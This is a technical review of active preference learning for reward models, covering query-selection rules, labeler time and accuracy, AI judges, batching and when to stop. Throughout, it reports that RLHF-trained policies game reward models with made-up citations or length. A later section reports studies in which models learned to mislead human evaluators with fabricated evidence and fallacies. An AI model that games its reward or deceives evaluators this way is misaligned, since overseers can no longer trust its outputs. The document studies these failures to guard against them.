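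The information-seeking rule, infomax, picks the pair whose predicted choice varies most across the ensemble. Double Thompson sampling draws one reward function from the ensemble and picks the response it scores highest. It then keeps drawing until a reward function scores a different response highest, and sends both responses to the labeler. A response is therefore compared only if it has some chance of being the best. Infomax could pick two poor responses whose order is uncertain, but double Thompson sampling would almost never compare them.

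Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the learned reward models by best-of-100 sampling on 2,048 new prompts, averaging over five runs. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that infomax kept collecting information whether or not it helped to find good responses. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the quality that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000. This is the most relevant evidence here because the queries were comparisons and the test used an optimizer. But infomax only approximates information gain, the labeler was simulated, and the policy that wrote the responses never changed.

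Double Thompson sampling has a fallback that could help with errors that all ensemble members share. If the same response ranks first in 30 further draws, the rule compares it with a randomly chosen response. A labeler would therefore still see a quirky response that every member ranks first. Dwaracherla and colleagues added the fallback only to make sure the two responses differ and didn't test it as a way to find exploits.

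Asghari and colleagues, an overlapping team, later returned to infomax's rule, but updated the policy throughout training. They may have returned to it because a policy in training produces fewer poor responses, which leaves fewer useless pairs for an information-seeking rule to choose. They compared this method with random pairs but not with double Thompson sampling, so the results don't show which rule is better for a changing policy.

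### Tests with demonstrations

In other tests, an expert demonstrates what to do instead of comparing two options. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares information gain about the reward, the value-at-risk rule of Brown and colleagues, and a new rule based on information about regret. The new rule classifies the regret from the current policy's action in each situation as zero, small or large, and selects the demonstration expected to reveal the most about these classes.

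In grids of 100 squares with only two possible starting squares, the new rule did much better than the other two when it weighted each square by how often the policy visits it, reaching zero regret within 50 questions. Without the weighting, it did about as well as the others. In smaller grids where the policy could start anywhere, all three rules performed similarly. These results, averaged over 16 random grids of each kind, fit the variation in which confident answers became rare, because knowing which situations matter helps most when many of the possible ones will rarely or never occur.

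Bajgar and colleagues also give an example in which value-at-risk selects the wrong question. A policy makes two choices in a row. The first gains or loses 2 points and the second gains or loses 10, but it is unknown which actions gain and which lose. Half of the runs begin at the second choice. Ignoring discounting, the worst possible regret is 24 points from the first choice onward and 20 from the second, so value-at-risk selects the first for a demonstration. That demonstration would lower the expected regret from 11 points to 10, while a demonstration of the second choice would lower it to 1. The mistake happens because value-at-risk counts later losses against an earlier choice. It doesn't arise if a response is a single decision, but it could for an agent that takes many steps. Bajgar and colleagues still consider value-at-risk a strong option because it did well in their experiments.

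In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rule on a larger problem, landing a simulated spacecraft. Their method, QVIRL, made this possible by approximating the posterior. They started with one expert demonstration, used each rule to choose from 100 situations, and had the expert show the next ten steps from each chosen situation. Averaged over ten runs, reward information gain and value-at-risk both did substantially better than random choice, but neither was clearly better than the other.

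Reward information gain depended heavily on the quality of the posterior. In small grids, it worked nearly as well with QVIRL as with a much slower method that samples from the true posterior. With AVRIL, an older approximation, it stopped making progress after ten questions. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL.

Even QVIRL was less reliable about unlikely outcomes. The researchers trained cautious policies to maximize the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. With QVIRL, this raised the worst-10% average only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the average over all plausible reward functions fell from 106 to 90. With samples from the true posterior, the worst-10% average rose from 59.9 to 62.1, and the overall average fell only from 112 to 108.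 Value-at-risk depends on the same unlikely outcomes, so an approximation that estimates averages well enough may still be too inaccurate for this rule.

### When information seeking costs regret

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) explains mathematically how information seeking can go wrong. It studies agents that learn how an environment works while acting in it, and that add an exploration bonus to each action's estimated value so that they keep trying actions they know little about. After N tries, the error in the estimated value is typically proportional to 1/√N, while the expected information gain is proportional to 1/N. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 reduces the error by a factor of 10 and the information gain by a factor of 100.

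A bonus proportional to information gain therefore soon becomes too small to make up for the remaining error, and an agent that has underestimated the best action may never try it again. Kandemir and Çelikok construct an environment with four states and two actions where this happens with a probability of at least 1 in 24, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If the bonus instead uses the square root of the information gain, scaled by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. But if the reward is fixed, this bonus has no better guarantee than simpler bonuses based on how often the agent has tried each action.

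Information gain has an advantage over a bonus designed for one goal at a time when someone chooses the goals after seeing the agent's data. The single-goal bonus can then fail, with regret growing almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The repaired information bonus keeps regret growing at a rate near the square root of that number because it covers the possible errors for every goal at once. Changing goals alone does not create this advantage, since goals fixed in advance add no extra regret in the analyzed family of environments. Older methods that limit the error for all goals together have the same advantage.

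This applies to preference labels only by analogy, because the agents in the theory lose reward whenever they try a bad action, whereas showing a labeler a bad response uses up only a label. The result about goals has a closer parallel in preference labeling, since an uncertainty estimate can be accurate for any response chosen in advance and still be wrong for the one an optimizer picks for its high score. Broad information protects against this error better than information about one expected policy, but it takes more labels.

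The theory also bears on how to mix the two aims. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, analyze a score of the form

β × information gain − expected regret

Learning provably converges on the truth, and total regret provably stays within a known limit, if β is large enough. This means that at each step, at least one query's information gain multiplied by β must be no smaller than its expected regret. If the best query gives 0.25 bits and has an expected regret of 0.5, β must be at least 2. A larger β raises both the limit on regret and the number of queries the proof requires. The proofs assume that the model is correct and that the information gain is calculated exactly.

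Kandemir and Çelikok found that expected regret falls like 1/√N and information gain like 1/N. At these rates β has to grow like √N, so a constant β would eventually be too small. Li and colleagues similarly recommend raising β when the expected information gain is small.

Mixed scores have some experimental support. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to problems such as tracking a chemical plume to decide where to send a response team. The formula reduced the risk of the final decision by up to 39% compared with greedy sampling. In a search for drugs, it found an average of 9.75 new families of active molecules, compared with 2.00 for greedy search. Greedy search is a weak baseline because it isn't designed to gather information, so the results don't show that a mixed score beats the value of information.

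### Combining the rules

In those problems, the query itself can have a good or bad outcome. A preference comparison has no such outcome, so a developer can instead use

value of information + β × information gain

where β is the number of points that a bit is worth. In the original example, B has the higher score as long as β is below 0.5. A small β is enough to prevent the premature stop in the 1% case. After one label on A, neither question has any value by itself, but both still carry information. If the answers on A agree, the mixed score selects A twice more and then turns to B. If that labeler prefers the plain answer, the probability of the bad case rises to 8.3% and the next label on B is worth 0.28 points. Calculating the value of two or three labels at a time is another way to avoid stopping early.

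When the developer knows which policy the labels are for, they should usually give consequences more weight than information gain. The value of information is practical to compute for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, double Thompson sampling is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only samples of the reward function. It chooses which responses to compare for a given prompt, so the developer still has to choose the prompts, preferably in proportion to how often the uncertain behavior will occur after optimization.

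Information gain deserves more weight early on, when infomax did well and forecasts of the policy are poor, and when several policies will share the reward model. A sensible time to switch to a rule based on consequences is when most selected pairs contain no response that any sampled reward function ranks near the top. Nobody seems to have tested when it is best to switch, so a developer could alternate the rules between batches and compare how much each improves the optimized policy.

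Value-at-risk is more useful as a safety check than as the only way to rank behaviors. The developer decides how large a loss is tolerable and how rarely it may be exceeded, then gives priority to any behavior that fails this test. The percentile has to be high enough to include the rare bad case. If the bad case has a 1% probability, for example, a 99.5% value-at-risk would equal the full loss of 5 points.

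Some labels should go to the policy's highest-scoring responses regardless of what these rules recommend, in case the posterior has wrongly ruled out a real failure. Two or three people should judge each kind of response, because a single unfavorable judgment may be a labeling mistake.

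## What informative comparisons ask of the people who label them

The comparisons a selection rule picks can take longer to judge than random ones, and people may get more of them wrong. The rules described so far don't account for the extra time because they only count labels, and most of the examples also assumed that all answers were equally reliable.

If random selection needs 1,000 labels at 56 seconds each, the work takes 15.6 hours. A rule that achieves the same result with 500 comparisons at 112 seconds each also takes 15.6 hours, so halving the labels saves no time. If people also label these comparisons less accurately, the rule does worse than random selection. When two possibilities are equally likely, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits, and one from someone who is right 75% of the time gives 0.19. At 75% accuracy, the 500 slow labels would give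 about as much information as 180 labels at 90% accuracy.

### Close calls and hidden differences

A comparison can be hard because the two responses are almost equally good, or because they are long. It can also be hard because one of them has a serious flaw that is difficult to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes near ties and hidden flaws with one formula:

log-odds of picking A = η + β(r(A) − r(B))

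Here β measures how much of the difference the labeler perceives, and η is the labeler's bias toward one response for some other reason, such as a familiar format. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where β is 1 and η is 0 for every comparison.

People pick the better response 60% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.4 and they see the whole difference, or if the rewards differ by 4 but β is only 0.1. A reward model trained on these answers will learn a difference of 0.4 in both cases. The made-up citations in the invented example could easily have a low β, because checking a citation takes a search, while length and fluency are obvious.

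The Fisher information in a label is proportional to β², so differences that are hard for labelers to see, where β is low, take many more labels to detect. If two responses are 4 points apart, a majority vote needs more than 60 labels to identify the better one 95% of the time when β is 0.1, but only one label when β is 1.

Differences in β between comparisons can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer the best to the second-best 60% of the time, the best to the worst 60% of the time, and the second-best to the worst 88% of the time, because that last difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. Yet a Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison ranks the second-best response first, because it beats the worst so often. The ranking depends on how often each pair is compared, which active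 selection changes.

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Giving each model a single score could not fully explain the votes, although the misfit was small. Mixing different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that attention is the cause.

### Questions that people find easy

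When the winner is in doubt, information gain favors comparisons with large, visible differences, which are easy to judge, over near ties. Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people find these questions easier. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, they got 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, an older rule that tends to produce near ties. The order was random, and participants didn't know which rule had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they could also tell the options apart more often, and they preferred the behavior learned from the information-gain questions.

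Informative questions therefore don't have to be hard. Simulated users gave slightly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to random ones. But those users followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so only small differences in reward could confuse them. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. If the reward functions disagree strongly about a response with made-up citations, the formula will treat the comparison as easy, even if a person would need a long time to check the citations.

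### What a label costs in minutes

The time per comparison varies widely. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), five people took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. Comparing saves less time when people have to read. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between comparing captions and rating them, because people spent much of the roughly 10 seconds per rating reading.

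He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 trained annotators on 4,200 comparisons of replies in short conversations. Excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, judgments took an average of 56 seconds for harmlessness and 57 for helpfulness. Longer texts took far more time when CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Simply choosing between them took 419 seconds, and agreement between annotators was only moderate.

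These differences are large enough to change which comparison is best. Suppose a pair of long answers provides 0.40 bits and takes 420 seconds to label, while a pair of short replies provides 0.15 bits and takes 56 seconds. The long pair provides 0.06 bits per minute and the short pair 0.16. A developer with a fixed number of labeler hours should divide each comparison's score by its expected labeling time, which they can predict from text length and past labeling records.

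The same applies to the value of information. In the previous section's example, a label on confident answers was worth 0.36 points and a label on writing style 0.20, so the label on confident answers is the better choice only if it takes less than 1.8 times as long.

Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the information gain. The penalty can reflect the time a question takes or how hard it is to interpret, and one version favors pairs that differ mainly in a single feature. A penalty for time requires choosing how many bits to subtract per minute, and that number can change which pair is selected. The long pair above scores higher at 0.02 bits per minute, while the short pair scores higher at 0.1.

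Dividing a comparison's score by its labeling time favors short responses. Length is one of the most common things a policy exploits, and avoiding long responses would leave that exploit unlabeled. One remedy is to rank comparisons by score per minute only against others of similar length, and to reserve some labeling time for each length.

Rushing labelers is also a poor way to reduce the cost. Imagine that they spot a hidden flaw 60% of the time in one minute and 95% of the time in five. If each response is equally likely to be the flawed one, the quick label gives 0.03 bits of information per minute and the slow one gives 0.14. Xing makes the more general point that a few careful labels can be worth more than many inattentive ones.

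Once a labeler has read both responses carefully, giving more detail can take little extra time. When CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators also mark the passages they liked or disliked and tick boxes to explain why, the whole task took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the choice alone. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the disliked passages, which produced new pairs for training. Human judges rated the resulting model above one trained on the plain choices (an Elo score of 1634 against 1465). Marked passages could also help with exploits, because they show whether a labeler who preferred the response with made-up citations liked it for the citations. Spoken explanations take much longer. In He and colleagues' study, annotators took about five minutes per comparison just to watch a replay of their work and explain their decisions aloud.

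### What response time adds

The time a person takes to answer also provides information. In Xing's second case study, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single answer gave 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time gave 0.035 bits about the size.

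Psychologists often explain such results with a drift-diffusion model. A person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option, and a larger difference makes the evidence accumulate faster. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, then

average choice / average decision time ∝ r(A) − r(B)

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the ratio of choice to response time to measure the reward difference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds response times especially useful when preferences are strong. Under the model, if the log-odds of picking A rise from 4 to 8, the probability of picking A rises only from 98% to almost 100%, which is hard to detect from choices, but the average decision time falls by about half. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds response times to the training loss in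 a way that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the reward.

For text, the benefit is less certain. Judging tilted bars tests perception rather than preference, and it involves almost no reading. When a comparison takes 56 or 419 seconds, differences in reading speed could easily hide a one-second difference in decision time. When He and colleagues gave a language model detailed records of annotators' clicks, scrolling and timing, it predicted the annotators' choices less accurately. They suspect that simpler summaries, such as total viewing time, might work better.

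Response time may also fail to distinguish hidden differences from ties. In the drift-diffusion model, a flaw that people cannot see slows them down just as a tie does. The experiment did not include hidden differences, because the bars were hard to judge only when they were nearly equal.

The experiment with the bars also suggests that the choice of labeler matters. Participants' slopes, which correspond to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For bars one step apart, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. An answer from the most sensitive person gives about nine times as much Fisher information about the difference as one from the least sensitive. If labelers of text vary as much, sending the most important comparisons to the most discerning people could help as much as a better selection rule.

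### Telling labelers what to look for

Another way to raise β is to tell people what the question is about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots that have already learned from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. The robot then learns a misleading weight for distance from people.

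Their method detects neglected features from the demonstrations and discards what the robot had inferred about them. It keeps the weights of features the person demonstrated well and sets those of irrelevant features close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain produces pairs of movements that differ in them. The robot can explain each question by naming the features it is unsure about and asking the person to focus on them.

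In simulation, the adjusted starting point improved the learned reward over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported. Merker and colleagues supplied the correct list of neglected features in this study, so it doesn't show how well people would do if the list were wrong.

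Explanations can narrow labelers' attention too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward got worse after the first few explained questions, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Asking labelers of a language model's responses to "check whether the cited papers exist" would expose invented citations, but they would also have to judge the whole response to show how much the fault matters. Someone would also have to suspect the exploit before writing that instruction.

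### Ties and repeated labels

Many comparisons have no clear winner. Voters declared a tie in 31% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons that Xing analyzed. In a study by He et al., annotators chose "neutral" in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments. Forcing annotators to choose in such cases adds noise, but dropping the ties wastes information.

Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with an "about equal" answer. If d is the difference r(A) − r(B) and δ is the smallest difference people notice, then

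P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + d))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ at 1, people answer "about equal" 46% of the time when the responses are equally good, but only 4% of the time when one is 4 points better. So when the reward model scores one response 4 points above another and a labeler calls them equal, that answer is about 11 times as likely if the responses are equally good as it is if the reward model is right. This is strong evidence of an overrated response, and a developer who discards ties would lose it.

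A comparison label is useful only if the labeler could see how the two options differ. The form should therefore separate "equally good", which is evidence about the reward, from "cannot tell", which is a reason to provide more time, better sources or a more expert judge.

Tie rates also reflect the labeler's habits. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), they ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those with higher tie rates agreed less with the consensus. Among ten annotators who did both of He and colleagues' tasks, the rates of neutral answers on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.73. Estimating δ separately for each labeler would correct for some of these differences.

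Asking several people the same question reduces random mistakes. How much it helps depends on how often each person is right, as this table shows for labelers who make their mistakes independently:

| Chance that one labeler is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 21 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 65% | 83% |
| 40% | 35% | 17% |

Three labels are worth collecting when people are usually right. When people are right 60% of the time, the majority of 21 labels still has a 17% chance of being wrong, and the same hours would probably be better spent on a few careful judgments. When most people are wrong, more labels make the majority more likely to be wrong.

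### Asking an AI judge first

A strong language model can settle some comparisons before a person sees them. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send a pair to an AI judge when a fast reward model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the judge may answer with a tie. On the hard part of one benchmark, a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters was right 46.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. For the same number of calls to the judge, sending it uncertain pairs improved accuracy more than sending it random pairs, and training on the resulting rewards produced better policies.

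Xu and colleagues use an uncertainty measure that reflects distance from the training data, not how close the predicted answer is to 50–50. They chose it because a better judge can correct an error on unfamiliar material but can't do much about real disagreement between people.

They used the judge during policy training, but a developer could also use it before human labeling. If the judge settles 70% of 1,000 uncertain comparisons, people label the other 300, which takes 4.7 hours instead of 15.6 at 56 seconds each. The saving will be smaller if the remaining comparisons are also hard for people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving such judges the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight labeled examples. Some of its later judges could also search the web, which should help them catch made-up citations.

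AI judges are imperfect substitutes for the people whose preferences matter. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and an AI judge agreed with them on 41 of the other 57, or 72%. Adding more judges may not help much, because judges can share the same errors. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites evidence that such errors can make a panel far less informative than its size suggests.

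This system also misses confident errors. If the reward model rates a quirky response as good with high confidence, the comparison will not go to the judge. If the judge is wrong but has high confidence, the comparison will not go to a person either. People should therefore label a random sample of the comparisons that the reward model and the judge have decided.

### When the exploit also fools the labeler

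In most of the examples so far, a few human labels expose an exploit. This fails if the response misleads people as well as the reward model. Suppose a developer initially considers a response with convincing but false claims equally likely to be better or worse than a plain one, and assumes that labelers are right 90% of the time. The response is in fact worse, but labelers are right only 40% of the time on this exploit. Ten labels would typically include six for the false response and four against. Each of the two extra votes multiplies its odds of being better by 9, so the developer's probability that it is better rises from 50% to 99%.

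The reward model then looks better on the usual checks. Its predictions match new human comparisons, and the members of an ensemble agree with one another. Information gain falls, so the selection rule selects other questions.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces such responses. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People approved wrong answers more often than before RLHF, by 24.1 points for questions and 18.3 for programs. In one of the question-answering tests, people did worse than guessing, misjudging 58.5% of the trained model's answers.

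Participants reported fabricated evidence, subtle fallacies and programs that were harder to read. People were also more often confident when they wrongly approved an output, so a "cannot tell" button would not have caught many of these cases. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on deliberately planted flaws did no better than chance here.

The training setup has serious problems, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the passages had been cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. When the researchers corrected these faults in one of the three experiments and used a newer model, accuracy rose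 from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study, and they consider the general risk plausible.

The original results are therefore poor evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. They are better evidence about labelers, who approved persuasive wrong answers when they had little time to check. Participants had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In a related finding, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported that RLHF raised the share of top ratings by 48% and also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common.

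Detecting this kind of exploit requires better judgments than the ones the reward model was trained on. A developer can have experts check a sample of comparisons with no time limit and full access to sources, then measure how often the ordinary labels agree with theirs. The sample should include both typical responses and the ones the optimizer favors most. If agreement is 80% on 100 typical pairs and 50% on 100 optimized ones, the 30-point gap is nearly five times its standard error. At half an hour each, these 200 checks would take 100 hours. Quick labelers could produce about 6,400 labels in that time, but if they are being fooled, collecting more of their labels will not reveal the exploit.

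## Batches, refitting, stopping and signs of trouble

Most of the selection rules above choose one comparison at a time, each after the previous answer arrives. In practice, many people label at once, and retraining a large reward model after every answer would take too much compute, so comparisons go out in batches.

### Filling a batch

The comparisons with the highest scores are often near-copies of one another. The disputed winner from the information-gain example scored 0.43 bits, but a second copy of it adds only 0.20. Ten copies together can provide at most 0.92 bits, rather than the 4.3 you would get by adding their scores, because the total uncertainty about whether A or B is better was only 0.92 bits.

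Searching for the best batch directly is impractical because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 comparisons from 200. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, tested several shortcuts on simulated robots. All start from the 200 highest-scoring candidates and treat two comparisons as similar if their feature differences Δφ are close. One shortcut sorts the candidates into ten clusters and takes the most central comparison from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar candidates until ten are left.

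The most elaborate shortcut uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favors varied sets. If two comparisons have scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity S between 0 and 1, the weight of the pair is

(q₁q₂)² (1 − S²)

A pair of comparisons worth 0.40 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, has a weight of 0.0025. Replacing one with a comparison worth 0.25 bits, whose similarity to the other is 0.2, raises the weight to 0.0096. For larger batches, the weight is the determinant of a matrix, and the algorithm adds whichever comparison raises it most.

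This method learned the reward fastest in four of five tasks, and successive elimination was fastest in the fifth. Taking the top scorers ranked last overall. The simulated users never made mistakes, and Biyik and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward, not the quality of a policy trained on it. Anyone using the method should first put the two responses in a consistent order, because swapping them reverses the sign of Δφ and makes a duplicate look like a different question.

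*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used real human labels and spread each batch over different prompts. The method scores each comparison by its information gain plus a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. The bonus shrinks each time the batch gains a similar prompt. Updating the scores takes little computation because the information gain stays fixed until the next refit. To predict people's choices equally well, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on one summarization dataset and 68% fewer on another. Different prompts can still test the same flaw. For example, ten unrelated questions, each with a long and a short answer, may all test a preference for length.

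Some repetition is useful because two labels can change the policy when one can't, as in the earlier example with confident answers. A batch should therefore contain two or three comparisons for each suspected exploit, and the diversity rule can determine the rest of the batch.

### When to refit

Larger batches save computation but rely on older scores. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them, because the first answers are the most informative, but they did not test this.

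Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the amount of information decide. Their algorithm collects pairs without labels and adds up ΔφΔφᵀ until the determinant of the sum has grown by a set factor. It then picks pairs for labeling by D-optimal design, and stops picking once they provide as much information as labeling every pair once would. After the labels arrive, it refits the reward and the policy. If the factor is 2 and the features are suitably scaled, the number of refits for d features and T pairs is at most

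(d / ln 2) × ln(1 + T/d)

With 10 features, this is 67 refits for 1,000 pairs and 100 for 10,000. With the 512 last-layer weights of a small language model, the limit for 10,000 pairs is about 2,200 refits, so a developer would need a much larger factor. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, where a program supplied the preferences, the method matched training on the true reward and used far fewer labels than a version that labeled every pair.

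This trigger responds to policy changes that show up in the features, because unfamiliar responses raise the determinant quickly. It will not respond to a new quirk that the features don't capture.

Between refits, the scores used to rank comparisons don't reflect the latest labels, and the pool still holds responses from an older policy. An outdated reward model does more harm if the policy keeps training against it, as Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen reward models. A developer should therefore also refit when the policy has moved a set KL distance from the one that supplied the last labels, or when the share of unfamiliar responses jumps. Updating only a last layer or a small ensemble of heads takes little computation, so a developer can do it after every batch and retrain the full model less often. The next section compares four schedules for collecting labels that Asghari and colleagues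 tested.

### Several rounds of RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers repeat the whole cycle. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model selected the better one. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran nearly every variant eight times.

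In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round's policy started again from the original one. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because the last reward model then had 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. But the collapse also disappeared when Wolf and colleagues used only the newest 1,000 labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, so fresh labels evidently help even if the training set doesn't grow.

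Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts a slowdown, with the second round adding 2.4 times as much improvement as the fourth.

Policies that continued from the previous round's policy did much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights led to steady improvement, but some badly overoptimized runs never recovered. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable, although it discards the progress of earlier rounds.

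Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, which revealed some remaining error that the averages hid. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round. They labeled a pair for every instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether well-chosen comparisons would reduce the number of rounds. It does suggest keeping every label and restarting the policy each round.

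### What to compare a new response with

The choice of the second response in a pair affects how much the developer can learn from the comparison. Suppose two good responses are worth 6 and 4, and the developer always compares them with a poor one worth 0. The good responses win 99.8% and 98.2% of the time. Telling them apart this way takes about 100 times as many labels as comparing them with each other.

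Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a fixed, weak comparison policy can make exploration very inefficient. In their example, the comparison policy nearly always gives a worthless response, so the new policy nearly always wins, and the comparisons don't show which of its two good responses is better. This problem can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the highest possible reward. The proof guarantees only a small loss, at least 0.01 points per round with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and doesn't establish how much the method usually loses.

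Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail too. In another of their examples, one response is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The algorithm favors responses whose advantage over a benchmark is uncertain, and the benchmark is mostly the best response. If the first comparison leaves out the best response, the algorithm moves to the other two and keeps comparing them with each other, which gives no information about the benchmark. With probability at least 16%, it loses at least half a point per round for e^(r/τ)/2 rounds, where r is the highest possible reward and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. If r is ten times τ, that is about 11,000 rounds.

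Li and Yan solve this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The previous policy then improves along with the current one, and the comparisons reduce the uncertainty that led the policy to change. They prove that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero without the exponential delay, but only for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and they ran no experiments. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues similarly compare a policy trained on a sampled reward function with one trained on the current best estimate.

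This pairing can miss exploits that both policies share. If both already make up citations, people's comparisons between them won't count against made-up citations. Some pairs should therefore match the newest policy against the original one. A weak opponent is useful because if the reward model scores a response far above the original policy's, but people prefer the original's, the reward model has made a large error.

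### When to stop

One reason to stop is that no plausible answers would change the policy. The developer has to check this for a whole batch, not for one label at a time. For best-of-n sampling, the developer can do this by drawing a reward function from the posterior, using it to simulate answers to the next batch, and updating the posterior on those answers. If the selected responses almost never change in several hundred such trials, the batch is not worth labeling.

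Stopping at that point may be too early if another policy will use the same reward model. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to judging a reward model only by the response it ranks first, because the model may still put the second and third in the wrong order. Their goal requires labeling until the winner of every pair is clear.

Another reason to stop is that the next batch would cost more than it is worth. Suppose a label costs $1, the policy will generate a million responses, and each point of reward is worth a tenth of a cent per response. Each label then has to raise the average reward by at least 0.001 points to cover its cost.

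In their work on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues measure both a question's cost and the information it provides in bits, and stop when every remaining question would cost more than the information it provides. In four simulated environments in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, this rule stopped at nearly the best time. It can stop slightly too early because an unexpected answer can make the next question more informative, though Bıyık and colleagues present it as optimal. In the earlier example, a label on confident answers gives 0.21 bits, and if the answer is unfavorable, a second label gives 0.53. If each label costs 0.25 bits, the rule stops before the first label. Asking for one label, and for a second only after an unfavorable answer, would give 0.31 bits on average at an average cost of 0.30.

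The developer can also stop once the policy is good enough. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) uses value-at-risk to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. The robot stops asking for more when there is high confidence that its regret is below a limit, or that it beats a baseline policy by a set percentage. The same test would work with comparisons. For example, a developer might stop when the 95% value-at-risk of the policy's regret falls below 0.2 points.

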